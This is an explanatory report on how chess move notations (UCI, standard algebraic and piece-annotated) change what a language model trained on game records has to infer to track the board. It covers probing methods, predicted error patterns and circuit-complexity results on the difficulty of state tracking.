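# How the Choice of Move Notation Affects Board-State Tracking in Chess Language Models

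## What do chess notations record, and what is board-state tracking?

A chess notation is a system for writing the moves of a chess game as text. Several systems are in common use, and they differ in whether they record the square a piece left, the square it reached, the kind of piece, or some combination of these. A practised player can follow a game in any of them.

Since about 2020, researchers have also used game records to study language models, which are programs that learn to predict how a text continues. They train a model on lists of moves, with no board or rulebook, and then test whether it can track where the pieces are. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed chess for this purpose because an ordinary program can compute the true position after every move, which nobody can do for the world described in a novel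 or a news story. The same games can be written in different notations, which raises the question of what effect, if any, the choice of notation has in such an experiment.

### The board, and the rules that cause trouble

The board has eight columns, called files, lettered a to h from White's left to right, and eight rows, called ranks, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. Each of the 64 squares is named by its file letter and rank number, such as e4. White's pieces begin on ranks 1 and 2, and Black's begin on ranks 7 and 8. Each piece is written as the first letter of its English name (K, Q, R, B), except the knight, which is N because K stands for the king. Pawns are written as P in notations that give them a letter.

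Each piece's basic movement is easy to describe. For example, bishops move along diagonals, rooks along files and ranks, and queens along all of these. The rules that matter here make a move depend on something besides the piece being moved.

Blocked paths are the simplest case. Bishops, rooks and queens cannot pass over other pieces, and no piece may land on one of its own colour. White's bishop on f1 cannot move at the start of a game because White's pawns stand on e2 and g2.

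A king under attack is "in check". The Laws of Chess, published by the international chess federation FIDE (2022), forbids any move that leaves or places the mover's own king in check. A piece is therefore "pinned" to a line if it is the only piece shielding its king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen attacking along that line, and it cannot move off the line. Recognizing a pin requires knowing where these three pieces stand and that no other piece stands between them.

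Castling moves two pieces in one turn. The king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. The squares between them must be empty, and the king may not start on, cross or land on an attacked square. Neither piece may have moved earlier in the game. Because this last condition depends on the game's history, two boards can look identical but differ in whether a player may castle.

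En passant is the only capture in which the captured piece is not on the square where the capturing piece lands. In a sample game in FIDE's Laws, White has a pawn on e5 when Black advances a pawn two squares, from d7 to d5. On the next move, White may capture that pawn as though it had advanced only one square. White's pawn moves to d6, and Black's pawn is removed from d5.

Finally, a pawn that reaches the far rank turns into a queen, rook, bishop or knight of the player's choice. Because of this rule, called promotion, a piece's starting square does not determine its type later in the game.

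### One game in three notations

Toshniwal and colleagues use a short opening as their running example. White and Black each advance the pawn in front of the king, then each brings out a knight. White advances another pawn, Black moves a pawn at the edge of the board one square, and White moves a bishop from f1 to b5. From here on, "move" means one player's turn, which chess programmers call a "ply", so this opening has seven moves.

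| Notation | The seven moves |
|---|---|
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 |
| SAN | e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 Bb5 |
| Piece-annotated | Pe2e4 Pe7e5 Ng1f3 Nb8c6 Pd2d4 Ph7h6 Bf1b5 |

UCI takes its name from the Universal Chess Interface, the protocol chess engines use to exchange moves with the programs that display the board. A UCI move consists of the starting square and the ending square, plus a letter if a pawn promotes. For example, e7e8q means that a pawn moves from e7 to e8 and becomes a queen. Castling is written as the king's move alone (e1g1 when White castles kingside), and captures and checks are not marked.

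Standard algebraic notation (SAN) is the notation players read in books. A move consists of the piece's letter and the square it moves to, with no letter for pawns. An x marks a capture, and a pawn capture starts with the file the pawn came from, as in exd6. A plus sign marks check, and a hash sign marks checkmate. O-O and O-O-O stand for kingside and queenside castling, and e8=Q records a pawn promoting to a queen. SAN moves range from two characters (d4) to seven (Qa6xb7#).

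SAN needs one further rule for when two pieces of the same type could move to the same square. The rule is set out in the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (rec.games.chess, 1994), which readers of an Internet newsgroup drew up so that chess programs could exchange games. The writer adds the starting file if that distinguishes the pieces, otherwise the starting rank, otherwise the whole starting square. Only legal moves count, so the way a move is written can depend on a piece elsewhere on the board. If White has knights on c3 and g1 that can both reach e2, their moves are written Nce2 and Nge2. But if White's king is on e1, a Black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the c3 knight is pinned and the g1 knight's move is written Ne2.

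UCI has no such variation. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of chess questions for testing general-purpose language models, uses UCI because the string identifies the move without reference to the position.

Piece-annotated notation is UCI with the type of the moving piece written before each move. It resembles the longer form of algebraic notation that FIDE accepts, which has moves like Ng1f3 but gives pawns no letter. Toshniwal and colleagues also write P for pawns. They trained some models on games in which only a random share of the moves had the piece letter.

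### Files and positions

Portable Game Notation (PGN), defined in the newsgroup's guide, is a format for whole games. A PGN file begins with labelled facts such as the players, date and result, then lists the moves in SAN, numbering each pair. The example game would read "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 4. Bb5". To convert a PGN collection to UCI, a program must replay each game on a virtual board to determine, for example, which knight went to f3.

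Standard notation allows more than one spelling of a move. FIDE lets players leave out the x and the plus sign, writes castling with zeros, and gives a promotion as d8Q without the equals sign, while PGN's strict export format allows only one spelling. Even carefully prepared records can contain errors. FIDE's Laws print their sample game in three styles, and at White's eighth move the long style puts the queen on d3, while the other two put it on e3. A human reader can ignore the discrepancy, but the three texts no longer lead to the same position.

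FEN, or Forsyth–Edwards Notation, is for positions and contains no moves at all. The position after the bishop's move to b5 is this line:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 1 4`

The first field describes the board from rank 8 down to rank 1. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares, so "2n4p" means two empty squares, a Black knight on c6, four more empty squares and a Black pawn on h6. The five remaining fields show that Black is to move (b), both players still have both castling rights (KQkq), no pawn has just advanced two squares (the hyphen), one move has been played since the last pawn move or capture, and the game is in its fourth pair of moves.

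### How a model receives the text

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Training on many games repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure, called next-token prediction, includes no explicit description of the pieces or the board.

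How to split the text into tokens is a separate choice from the notation. Toshniwal and colleagues treat each square name as one token. Their vocabulary has 77 entries: the 64 squares, six piece letters, four promotion letters, and three markers for the start of a game, its end, and padding. Making each whole UCI move a token would take a much larger vocabulary, because there are 1,968 possible move strings. Of these, 1,792 are ordered pairs of squares that a queen's or knight's move can connect, and 176 are promotions. Splitting the text into single characters keeps the vocabulary tiny but makes the sequences long.

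| Notation and cut | Tokens for the bishop's move | Tokens for all seven moves |
|---|---|---|
| UCI, whole moves | 1 | 7 |
| UCI, squares | 2 | 14 |
| Piece-annotated, letters and squares | 3 | 21 |
| SAN, characters | 3 | 23 |
| UCI, characters | 4 | 34 |
| PGN move list, characters | 3 | 35 |
| Piece-annotated, characters | 5 | 41 |

(The totals for characters include the spaces between moves and, for PGN, the move numbers.)

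Notations that use more tokens per move fill more of a model's context and can slow training. The models of Toshniwal and colleagues could take in at most 512 tokens. An average game in their data ran to about 75 moves, which is 150 tokens as bare squares and 225 with a piece letter on every move. The researchers initially put a separator token between moves, but dropped it because training was faster without it and the results were no worse.

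How a move is split into tokens also determines when the model has to choose each part of it. With whole-move tokens, the model makes one choice per turn. With square tokens, it first chooses which piece to move by giving that piece's current square, then chooses a destination. With SAN split into characters, it may start by choosing a type of piece, such as a bishop, and never specify which bishop moves.

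### Board state and tracking

The board state specifies which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares. Each square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour. The first field of a FEN line contains exactly this information. The full game state also includes the other five fields.

State tracking means working out the current state of some world from a sequence of changes to it. A reader does it when a character in a story puts the keys in a drawer and someone else moves them. In chess the task has an exact form. If s₀ is the starting position, mₜ the move at turn t and f the rules for carrying out a move, then

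sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, mₜ).

A chess program stores s and applies f once per turn. A model trained on game records gets only the m's, not s₀ or f, so it has to learn some substitute for both to predict well beyond the familiar openings. Toshniwal and colleagues note that to produce a legal next move, the model has to infer whose turn it is, represent the locations of all the pieces, select one that can move, and move it within the rules.

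The three notations are interchangeable for anyone who already has the starting position s₀ and the rules f, because each notation then determines every position in the game. The choice of notation can matter only for a learner that has to infer s₀ and f from the text, where the clues depend on how the moves are written.

Researchers can test general-purpose chatbots on tracking directly. Wen and colleagues give them a FEN line and one to fifteen UCI moves, and ask for the resulting FEN line. A model trained only on moves cannot answer in FEN, so researchers have to measure its tracking less directly.

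One of these is the linear probe. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers h, called activations (768 per layer in the main model of Toshniwal and colleagues). For a given square, the probe computes a score for each of the 13 possible contents as a weighted sum of these numbers, Wh + b, and predicts the content with the highest score. Researchers fit W and b on positions where they know the true board, without changing the language model, and test the probe on other games. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain the square's contents in an easily readable form. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might itself reconstruct the board from traces of the moves, and its accuracy would then reveal little about the language model. Even an accurate linear probe doesn't show whether the model uses this information.

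Probe accuracy has two measures that are easy to confuse. Per-square accuracy is the share of squares the probe classifies correctly, while exact-board accuracy is the share of positions in which it gets all 64 squares right. Per-square accuracy can be misleadingly high. In the example game, the seven moves have changed the contents of 14 squares, so always predicting the starting position would still get 50 out of 64 squares right, or 78%, but would have an exact-board accuracy of zero.

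The other common measure is the legal-move rate, the share of a model's moves that the rules allow in the position. The researcher feeds the model a game up to some point, takes the model's most probable continuation, and uses a chess program to check whether it is legal. Studies differ in how much of the move they supply. Toshniwal and colleagues often give the starting square and ask only for the ending square, which is easier than producing the whole move. After the first six moves of the example and the token f1, five ending squares are legal: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6.

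Legality is a low standard in one respect, because a terrible move can be legal. Early in a game, a model can also make legal moves by repeating openings it memorized after seeing them thousands of times, so Toshniwal and colleagues tested theirs on sequences of 51 to 100 moves that did not occur in the training games. When a model moves a bishop through a pawn, the move alone doesn't show whether the model lost track of the pawn or never learned that bishops cannot jump.

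## What does a model have to infer under each notation?

All three notations determine the same positions, but reconstructing the board takes different work under each. One way to compare them is to work out by hand which piece, if any, stands on each square. This separates the facts the text states directly from those that take several steps to infer, which gives some idea of where a model is likely to go wrong. The comparison is an analysis of the notations, not a finding about trained models, which may use quite different methods.

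To keep things simple, suppose at first that the reader already knows the starting position and the rules.

### UCI: easy to see where, harder to see what

An ordinary move changes two squares. It empties the square it starts from and fills the square it ends on, and a UCI move contains both. The last move to involve a square therefore settles whether anything stands there:

- If the square last appeared as an ending square, it is occupied.
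- If it last appeared as a starting square, it is empty.
- If it has never appeared, it is as it was at the start of the game, so it is occupied on ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8 and empty elsewhere.

Captures need no special treatment, because the capturing piece takes over the captured piece's square. A piece's colour is also easy to infer, because it belongs to whoever last moved a piece to that square, and White makes the odd-numbered moves and Black the even-numbered ones.

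The type of piece takes more work. Consider this opening:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 g8f6 f3e5 d7d6 e5c4`

To find out what stands on c4, the reader has to trace the piece back through its moves. It came to c4 from e5, to e5 from f3, and to f3 from g1. No earlier move ended on g1, so the piece is the White knight that started the game there. The reader also has to pick the right earlier move at each step. The move e7e5 also ended on e5, and a reader who traces the piece back to e7 will wrongly conclude that c4 holds a pawn.

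Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the starting and ending squares of move i. The type of the piece on square s after t moves is then

type(s, t) = type(aᵢ, i − 1), where i is the latest move up to t with bᵢ = s.

The trace stops when it reaches a square that no earlier move ended on, because the starting position shows which piece was there. It also stops at a promotion, because the last letter of that move gives the new piece type. The trace takes one lookup for each move the piece has made, so a queen that has moved ten times requires ten lookups.

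Sometimes the shape of a move shortens this. Only knights move in an L, so e5c4 alone would have identified the knight on c4. Other shapes only narrow the choice. A long diagonal move could be a bishop's or a queen's, and a long straight one a rook's or a queen's. In the following game, the last move brings a White piece to b3:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5a4 g8f6 e1g1 f8e7 f1e1 b7b5 a4b3`

A bishop, queen or king could make the moves a4b3 and b5a4. The move f1b5 is too long for a king, but ruling out a queen requires knowing that a bishop starts on f1.

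Castling, the most common exception to these rules, occurs in the same game. The move e1g1 gives the king's squares but not the rook's. Two moves later White plays f1e1. A reader who traces the piece on e1 back to f1 finds no earlier move ending there and concludes that it is the bishop that started on f1, but it is the rook, which castling moved to f1. The occupancy rule also fails, because h1 has not appeared in any move and so still counts as occupied.

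To correct for this, the reader has to recognize castling. The string e1g1 is not enough by itself, since a rook or queen on e1 could make the same move. But nothing can capture a king, so the first appearance of e1 in any game must be White's king leaving it. The move e1g1 is therefore castling if e1 has not appeared before, and an ordinary move otherwise.

En passant is rarer but more awkward. Suppose Black's pawn has just played d7d5 and White replies e5d6. If the piece on e5 was a pawn, it has captured the pawn on d5, and d5 is now empty even though the last move to mention it ended there. If the piece was a bishop, Black's pawn is still on d5. Because the type of one piece determines whether another is still on the board, a mistake in tracing the first piece can lead to a mistake about which squares are occupied.

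A chess program stores the board and updates it at each move, so it never has to trace back through earlier moves. A language model would have to build some equivalent of that stored board. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) argue in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this is formally hard when moves are written as pairs of squares but may be easier in standard notation.

### SAN: easy to see what, harder to see whether it is still there

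SAN has the opposite difficulty. The last move onto a square gives the piece's type, since Nf3 puts a knight on f3, e4 puts a pawn on e4, and e8=Q puts a queen on e8. But SAN seldom includes the square a piece left. A reader who sees Nf3 early in the game has to work out which knight made each of White's later knight moves to know whether the knight is still on f3 ten moves later.

For a single move, that takes up to five steps:

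1. List the squares where the player has a piece of that type.
2. If the move includes an extra file letter or rank number, drop the squares that don't match it.
3. Drop any piece that could not reach the ending square even on an empty board.
4. Drop any piece with something in its way.
5. Drop any piece that would expose its own king by making the move.

Exactly one piece is left. The reader clears its square and puts it on the ending square.

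The steps needed depend on the piece. A player has only one king and usually one queen, so step 1 is enough for them. Each bishop stays on squares of one colour, so step 3 separates the two. A pawn capture also determines the starting square. In exd6, White's pawn must have come from e5, because the e gives the file and a pawn captures one rank forward. For a pawn advance such as White's e4, the pawn came from e3 if there was a pawn on that square, and from e2 otherwise.

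In SAN, the difficulty of inferring which piece moved comes mostly from knights and rooks. In the sample game in FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, Black castles kingside on move 9, leaving rooks on a8 and f8, and plays Re8 on move 10. The reader has to know that Black's bishop on c8 and queen on d8 block the a8 rook from reaching e8. Neither of those pieces has moved, so c8 and d8 have not appeared in the text. The other rook reached f8 by castling, which SAN records without naming any squares.

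Errors can also carry over from one move to the next. Step 1 uses the board the reader has built from all the earlier moves, so if the reader moved the wrong knight on move 5, the list of knights will be wrong on move 12. Errors persist less under UCI because each move replaces whatever the reader believed about the squares where it starts and ends.

The missing starting square is also why Toshniwal and colleagues did not use SAN in their experiments. In their running example, the letter B alone could mean White's bishop on f1 or the one on c1.

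### A pinned knight

Step 5 sounds like a technicality, but it comes up in a well-known opening:

1\. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4 4. e3 O-O 5. Ne2

Before White's fifth move, White has knights on c3 and g1. Both are a knight's move from e2, which is empty because its pawn has advanced to e3. Knights jump over other pieces, so neither can be blocked, and after four steps the reader still has two candidates.

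White's pawn left d2 on the first move, so Black's bishop on b4 pins the knight on c3 to the king on e1. Only the knight on g1 can legally move to e2, so strict SAN omits the letter that would identify it.

The text contains only b4 and c3 of the four squares on the diagonal from b4 to e1. The reader has to infer from the move d4 that d2 is empty, and from the lack of any king move by White that the king is still on e1. (The O-O on move 4 is Black's.) The text also omits g1, the square the knight leaves.

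In UCI the same game is:

`d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 e7e6 b1c3 f8b4 e2e3 e8g8 g1e2`

A reader can update the board after g1e2 without noticing the pin, or knowing that pins exist.

Suppose a SAN reader picks the wrong knight and places White's knights on e2 and g1 instead of e2 and c3. Only two of the 64 squares are wrong, so per-square accuracy is still about 97%. Later moves may reveal the mistake. If the game continues 5...d5 6. a3 Be7 7. cxd5 Nxd5 8. Nxd5, neither of the reader's White knights can reach d5, and a careful reader would realize that something had gone wrong earlier. The reader would then have to go back and correct the board, which is harder than getting it right the first time.

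The example depends on strict notation. A player who wrote Nge2 to be safe would show which knight moved, but a collection converted by a program that follows the PGN rules will have Ne2.

### Piece-annotated notation: one lookup

In piece-annotated notation, the last knight move is written Ng1e2, which shows that a knight (N) has left g1 empty and now occupies e2. Except in three cases, the reader can determine the contents of any square that has appeared from its last appearance alone.

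- Castling is Ke1g1, and the reader still has to move the rook. It is easier to recognize than in UCI, since a king moves two squares only when it castles.
- En passant is Pe5d6, a pawn moving diagonally to an empty square. The reader still has to remove the captured pawn from d5.
- In a promotion such as Pe7e8q, the letter P describes the piece that left e7. The piece now on e8 is a queen, so the last letter overrides the first.

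*Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess* (Maag and Schmid, 2023), a student project, uses the same format under the name xLAN, with moves such as Pe2e4.

| | UCI | SAN | Piece-annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the square occupied? | Look up its last appearance | Find the last arrival, then work out whether that piece has since left | Look up its last appearance |
| Which colour? | Whoever made the last move there | Whoever made the last move there | Whoever made the last move there |
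| Which type of piece? | Trace the piece back through all its moves | Read the letter on the last arrival | Read the letter on the last arrival |
| Castling | Recognize it from the king's move and add the rook's | Fill in all four squares | Recognize it from the king's move and add the rook's |
| En passant | Identify the mover as a pawn, then remove the other pawn | Notice a capture on an empty square, then remove the pawn | Notice a pawn moving diagonally to an empty square, then remove the other pawn |
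| Promotion | Stop the trace at the last letter | Read the letter after the equals sign | Use the last letter in place of P |
| The knight's move to e2 | No need to see the pin | Must see the pin | No need to see the pin |

Toshniwal and colleagues use two versions of annotated notation. In UCI + AP ("always piece type"), every move has its piece letter in both training and testing, so one lookup is always enough. In UCI + RAP ("randomly annotated piece type"), each training move has a letter with some fixed probability, but the game histories at test time have none. The letters can help the model learn to trace pieces, but at test time it has to trace them just as a plain UCI model does.

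Including a piece letter in every move may also have a drawback. When the notation always gives the piece's type, training puts less pressure on the model to learn to track the piece. Whether this matters depends on whether the model will always be given the letters.

### What the extra marks in SAN reveal

SAN contains information that neither square-based notation does. Most of it isn't needed to update the board, but a reader can use it to check or correct the board.

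An x means that an enemy piece stood on the ending square, except in en passant. If the reader's board shows that square as empty and the move isn't en passant, the reader has made a mistake. When writers always mark captures, a move without an x ended on an empty square, and the number of pieces left on the board is 32 minus the number of x's so far. A UCI reader can get the same total only by working out which moves were captures.

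A plus sign, which marks check, can show that several squares are empty. On move 8 of FIDE's sample game, White plays Qe3+ while Black's king is on e8. If the queen is giving the check, then e4, e5, e6 and e7 must all be empty. The model still has to infer which piece is giving check, because the sign looks the same when the move opens a line for another piece. The sign also means that Black's next move has to deal with the check, which rules out most of the moves Black would otherwise have. The hash sign for checkmate reveals even more about the position, but it doesn't help with tracking later moves because the game is over.

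A reader can learn about the piece that did not move from the disambiguating letters. On move 9 of the same game, White plays Nbd2. The b shows that the knight came from the b-file and that White has another knight, on a different file, that could legally have gone to d2. That knight must be on c4, e4, f1 or f3, and in this game it is on f3. The lack of a letter can provide similar information. In the pinned-knight example, a reader who knows that White has knights on c3 and g1 can tell from the bare Ne2 that one of them was unable to move, though not which one.

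How much a model has to infer from algebraic notation depends on which marks the writer includes. FIDE makes most of them optional, and in the second version of its sample game, Qxd4 becomes Qd4 and Qe3+ becomes Qe3. Two data sets could therefore both use algebraic notation but differ considerably in how much information they contain about the position.

### Writing the marks correctly

A language model learns by predicting the text, so it has to write these marks as well as read them. To predict whether a plus sign follows Qe3, it has to infer where Black's king is and whether anything stands between the king and the queen. The choice between Ne2 and Nge2 depends on whether the knight on c3 is pinned. A model that writes one character at a time has to make some of these choices before it writes the destination square. To write an x after N, for example, it must in effect have already chosen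 a capture.

The marks make SAN easier to predict when they appear in the history, because they give hints about the position, but harder when the model has to predict the marks themselves, because that requires knowledge of the position. A model trained on UCI never has to predict them, so knowing that a move gives check helps it only because check affects which reply is likely.

Training directly corrects a model that gets a plus sign wrong, which could push it to track the king's surroundings more accurately. But the model also uses some of its capacity for spelling, and it could learn part of that spelling without tracking the board, since certain moves in certain openings nearly always give check. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

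### The rest of the game state

A model may need to track more than the contents of the squares. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, train models on UCI moves to output the full game state after every move, using 64 labels for the squares and 11 for the other fields of a FEN line. No single notation is the easiest for inferring all of those fields.

Castling rights are easiest to track with square-based notation. White keeps the right to castle kingside until e1 or h1 appears in the text, because either square's appearance means that the king or rook has moved or the rook has been captured. With SAN, the model again has to infer which rook moved, to determine whether any of White's rook moves came from h1.

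SAN makes it easiest to track the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The model only has to count back to the last move that contains an x or starts with a lowercase letter. With UCI, it would have to work out whether each move captured a piece or moved a pawn.

En passant depends on whether a pawn has just advanced two squares. Pd7d5 shows this directly. With d7d5, the model has to infer that the piece was a pawn, and with d5, that the pawn came from d7 and not d6.

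### What a model has to learn first

So far, this report has assumed a reader who knows the starting position and the rules. A model starts without this knowledge, and some notations make it easier to infer than others.

In piece-annotated games, the first move out of g1 always has an N in front of it, so a model can learn from the letter alone which piece starts there. In UCI games, the model has to learn that the first move out of g1 is always L-shaped and that the piece that makes it keeps making L-shaped moves. In SAN games, g1 may not appear in the opening. The model can learn that Nf3 is often possible early in the game and that a second Nf3 rarely follows soon after. A knight on g1 explains this pattern, but the model has no direct evidence of the knight's starting square.

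Tokenization matters here too. If each square is a token, as in the models of Toshniwal and colleagues, then finding the last appearance of e5 means finding the last copy of one token. Walker and Lyons instead make each whole move a token. Thirty-five different moves end on e5 (27 along a queen's lines and 8 by a knight), and nothing in their tokens shows that they share a square. The model has to learn this from how the moves are used before it can find the last appearance of e5.

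### Predictions

If trained models carry out something like these procedures, but imperfectly, the notation should affect which mistakes they make as well as how many.

UCI models should mistake the type of a piece more often than they mistake whether a square is occupied or which side owns the piece. A probe might find a bishop where there is a queen, or a queen where there is a rook, since these pieces share some of their moves. These mistakes should be more common for pieces that have moved more often, because the model has to trace them back through more moves. Knights should be an exception, since their last move identifies them. Mistakes about occupancy should cluster on the squares involved in castling and en passant, and those involving en passant may be more persistent because models see few examples of it.

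The moves a UCI model chooses should show the same weakness. Toshniwal and colleagues sort illegal moves by their cause. They define a syntax error as a move that the piece on the starting square could not make on any board, such as a bishop moving along a file. They have separate categories for moves blocked by another piece and moves that leave the player's own king in check. Adding piece letters should reduce syntax errors most. It should reduce blocked moves less, because UCI already makes it easy to tell which squares are occupied.

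SAN models should make nearly the opposite mistakes. They should usually be right about the type of a piece that has just moved, but they should sometimes keep a copy of it on the square it came from, so that a probe finds three White knights when there are only two. They should also sometimes move the wrong one of two similar pieces, which makes two squares wrong. These errors should be most common for rooks and knights, less common for bishops, and very rare for kings.

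The pinned knight allows a more direct test. If Black's bishop goes to e7 instead of b4, there is no pin, and White's fifth move is written Nge2 instead of Ne2. The move is the same, but the notation now shows which knight moved. A SAN model that fails to account for pins should track c3 and g1 less accurately after Ne2 than after Nge2. A UCI model should show little difference, because the move is written g1e2 both times.

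This opening is so common that a model could remember which knight moves, so the test would need positions the model has not seen. These could come from games in which both sides choose legal moves at random. Walker and Lyons built a test set of 10,000 such games to find out whether models had learned the rules or only the habits of human players. Testing two models that differ only in notation on the same random games would show whether their mistakes differ as this analysis predicts.

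## Is tracking harder in principle when only squares are given?

With UCI, finding out what kind of piece stands on a square can mean tracing it back through all its moves. Merrill and colleagues prove that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no method can track every sequence of UCI moves in a fixed number of parallel steps. Their paper is mainly about state-space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), and chess is one of its examples.

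### Fixed depth and growing depth

A transformer passes text through a series of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once. A 12-layer model therefore performs 12 rounds of computation whether the game has lasted 10 moves or 1,000.

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problems matter here:

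- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates if the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

In both classes, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

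Some tracking problems are easy, such as Merrill and colleagues' example of a light switch. To tell whether the switch is on after a series of flips, a circuit only has to count the flips, which threshold gates do well.

Rearranging five objects is harder. The problem is to work out the combined effect of a long list of permutations from S₅, the set of all 120 permutations of five objects. A circuit can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for a list of 1,024. That puts the problem in NC¹. Barrington proved in 1989 that it is also complete for NC¹, meaning that a very simple circuit can translate any other problem in NC¹ into it. If fixed-depth TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. With four objects or fewer, the problem is in TC⁰.

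### From permutations to chess moves

Merrill and colleagues define chess tracking as taking a starting position and a list of UCI moves and returning the final position, or a null answer if any move is illegal. They ignore draws. Their proof shows how to use a solver for this problem to solve the five-object problem.

The five objects are a Black rook on a8 and Black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Twelve moves swap the pieces on a8 and c8:

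`a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1`

Black moves first. White only shuffles a piece between a1 and b1 to use up its turns. One Black piece goes from a8 to a7, c7 and c8, while the other goes from c8 to c6, a6 and a8. At the end the two Black pieces have traded places, nothing else has changed, and it is Black's turn again, so another swap can follow.

All of Black's moves run along a file or a rank, so a rook or a queen could make any of them. The same twelve moves therefore swap the pieces on a8 and c8 no matter which of the five pieces they are. The pattern also works for any other pair of the five squares, as long as the squares in front of them are empty. Since any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, a fixed sequence of at most 48 moves can produce each of the 120 permutations.

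A circuit translates a list of permutations into chess by replacing each permutation with the chess moves that spell it, without looking at the rest of the list. The chess solver then returns the final position, and the rook is on a8 if and only if the first object is back in first place. Checking each of the five objects in the same way would show whether they are all back where they started.

Chess tracking in UCI is therefore at least as hard as the S₅ problem. It is also in NC¹, because chess has finitely many possible positions and the method of combining updates in pairs works for any system with finitely many states. Together, these two facts make it NC¹-complete.

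Merrill and colleagues note that the position with four queens can arise in a real game, and that the moves are legal apart from the rule about repeated positions. Black would need to promote at least three pawns. This matters for language models trained on whole games, which always start from the ordinary opening position. A fixed series of moves leading to the four-queen position could be placed before any list of swaps, so the hard cases include games written in the same form as the training data.

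Two of the same researchers had already proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can give the correct board after every sequence of UCI moves, no matter how much data it trains on. Merrill and colleagues show that the same limit applies to common state-space models. The limit doesn't apply to a traditional recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each token.

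### What happens if every move names its piece

Merrill and colleagues do not analyse piece-annotated notation, so what follows is a test of their proof and not a published result.

The proof depends on the move a8a7 looking the same for a rook and a queen. In annotated notation, the swap of a8 and c8 has three spellings:

| Where the rook starts | Black's first two moves |
|---|---|
| a8 | Ra8a7, Qc8c6 |
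| c8 | Qa8a7, Rc8c6 |
| Another square | Qa8a7, Qc8c6 |

To choose the right spelling, the translating circuit would need the rook's position, which is what the chess solver was supposed to compute. If the letters are already given, finding the rook is easy, because it is on the square where the last move starting with R ended, or on a8 if there is no such move. Replacing the rook with a fifth queen would give each move a single spelling again, but swapping identical queens leaves the board unchanged.

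So this reduction fails. That doesn't prove that the annotated problem is easy, because a different construction might succeed. But there is a more direct argument that it is easy.

In annotated notation, the text of a move determines every change it makes to the board, except for en passant, which a reader can recognize by also checking whether the previous move was a pawn's two-square advance over the landing square. Each square therefore contains whatever the last move to affect it put there. A circuit can find that move at fixed depth by checking every move in parallel to see whether it affects the square and whether any later move does. It can also test all the moves for legality in parallel, and it will catch the first illegal one because the board before that move is still correct. If this argument is right, annotated tracking is in TC⁰, and even in AC⁰, the smaller class without threshold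 gates.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for variables in computer programs. Tracking variables is in AC⁰ when each update assigns a stated value, such as x = 4, but it can be as hard as S₅ when updates swap variables. A UCI move resembles the harder kind because g1f3 puts whatever was on g1 on f3, while an annotated move also names the piece.

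The paper also tests this difference, though not with chess. Its benchmark takes sequences that contain swaps and replaces each swap with the value it would have copied, much as a piece letter names the piece being moved. Transformers trained on up to 256 updates learned the version with stated values at those lengths, but did not fully learn the version with swaps. They also made mistakes on longer sequences with stated values, so a trained model can still be unreliable on a problem in an easy class.

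Adding the letters is itself hard. If a fixed-depth circuit could add them to any UCI game, a second could read the board from the result, and together they would solve the UCI problem at fixed depth. The board is easy to read from annotated notation because the program that converted the games has already tracked it.

The easy case therefore covers the UCI + AP models of Toshniwal and colleagues, but not their UCI + RAP models, to which the worst cases of plain UCI still apply at test time.

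The number of hints in the text can also matter in practice. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote permutations of five variables as program code, with print statements that revealed part of the state at intervals. They fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer on traces of 64 commands, and its accuracy fell as they reduced the reveals from every command to every fourth. They printed only part of the state because a full printout would have let the model ignore all the earlier permutations.

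### Whether standard notation makes tracking easy

Merrill and colleagues say in a footnote that standard algebraic notation (SAN) may make tracking easier, but they do not prove it. Their reduction fails in SAN because SAN also names the piece. The argument that annotated notation is easy to track fails in SAN too, because the text of a SAN move doesn't determine which square the move empties.

Suppose Black has one rook on a5 and another on either c5 or c7, the other squares between a5 and f5 are empty, and Black plays Rf5. If the second rook is on c5, it blocks the first, so it must have moved. If the second rook is on c7, it cannot reach f5, so the rook on a5 moved. The same text therefore describes a move from c5 in one position and from a5 in the other. Strict SAN adds no letter to identify the rook because only one rook can reach f5 in each case.

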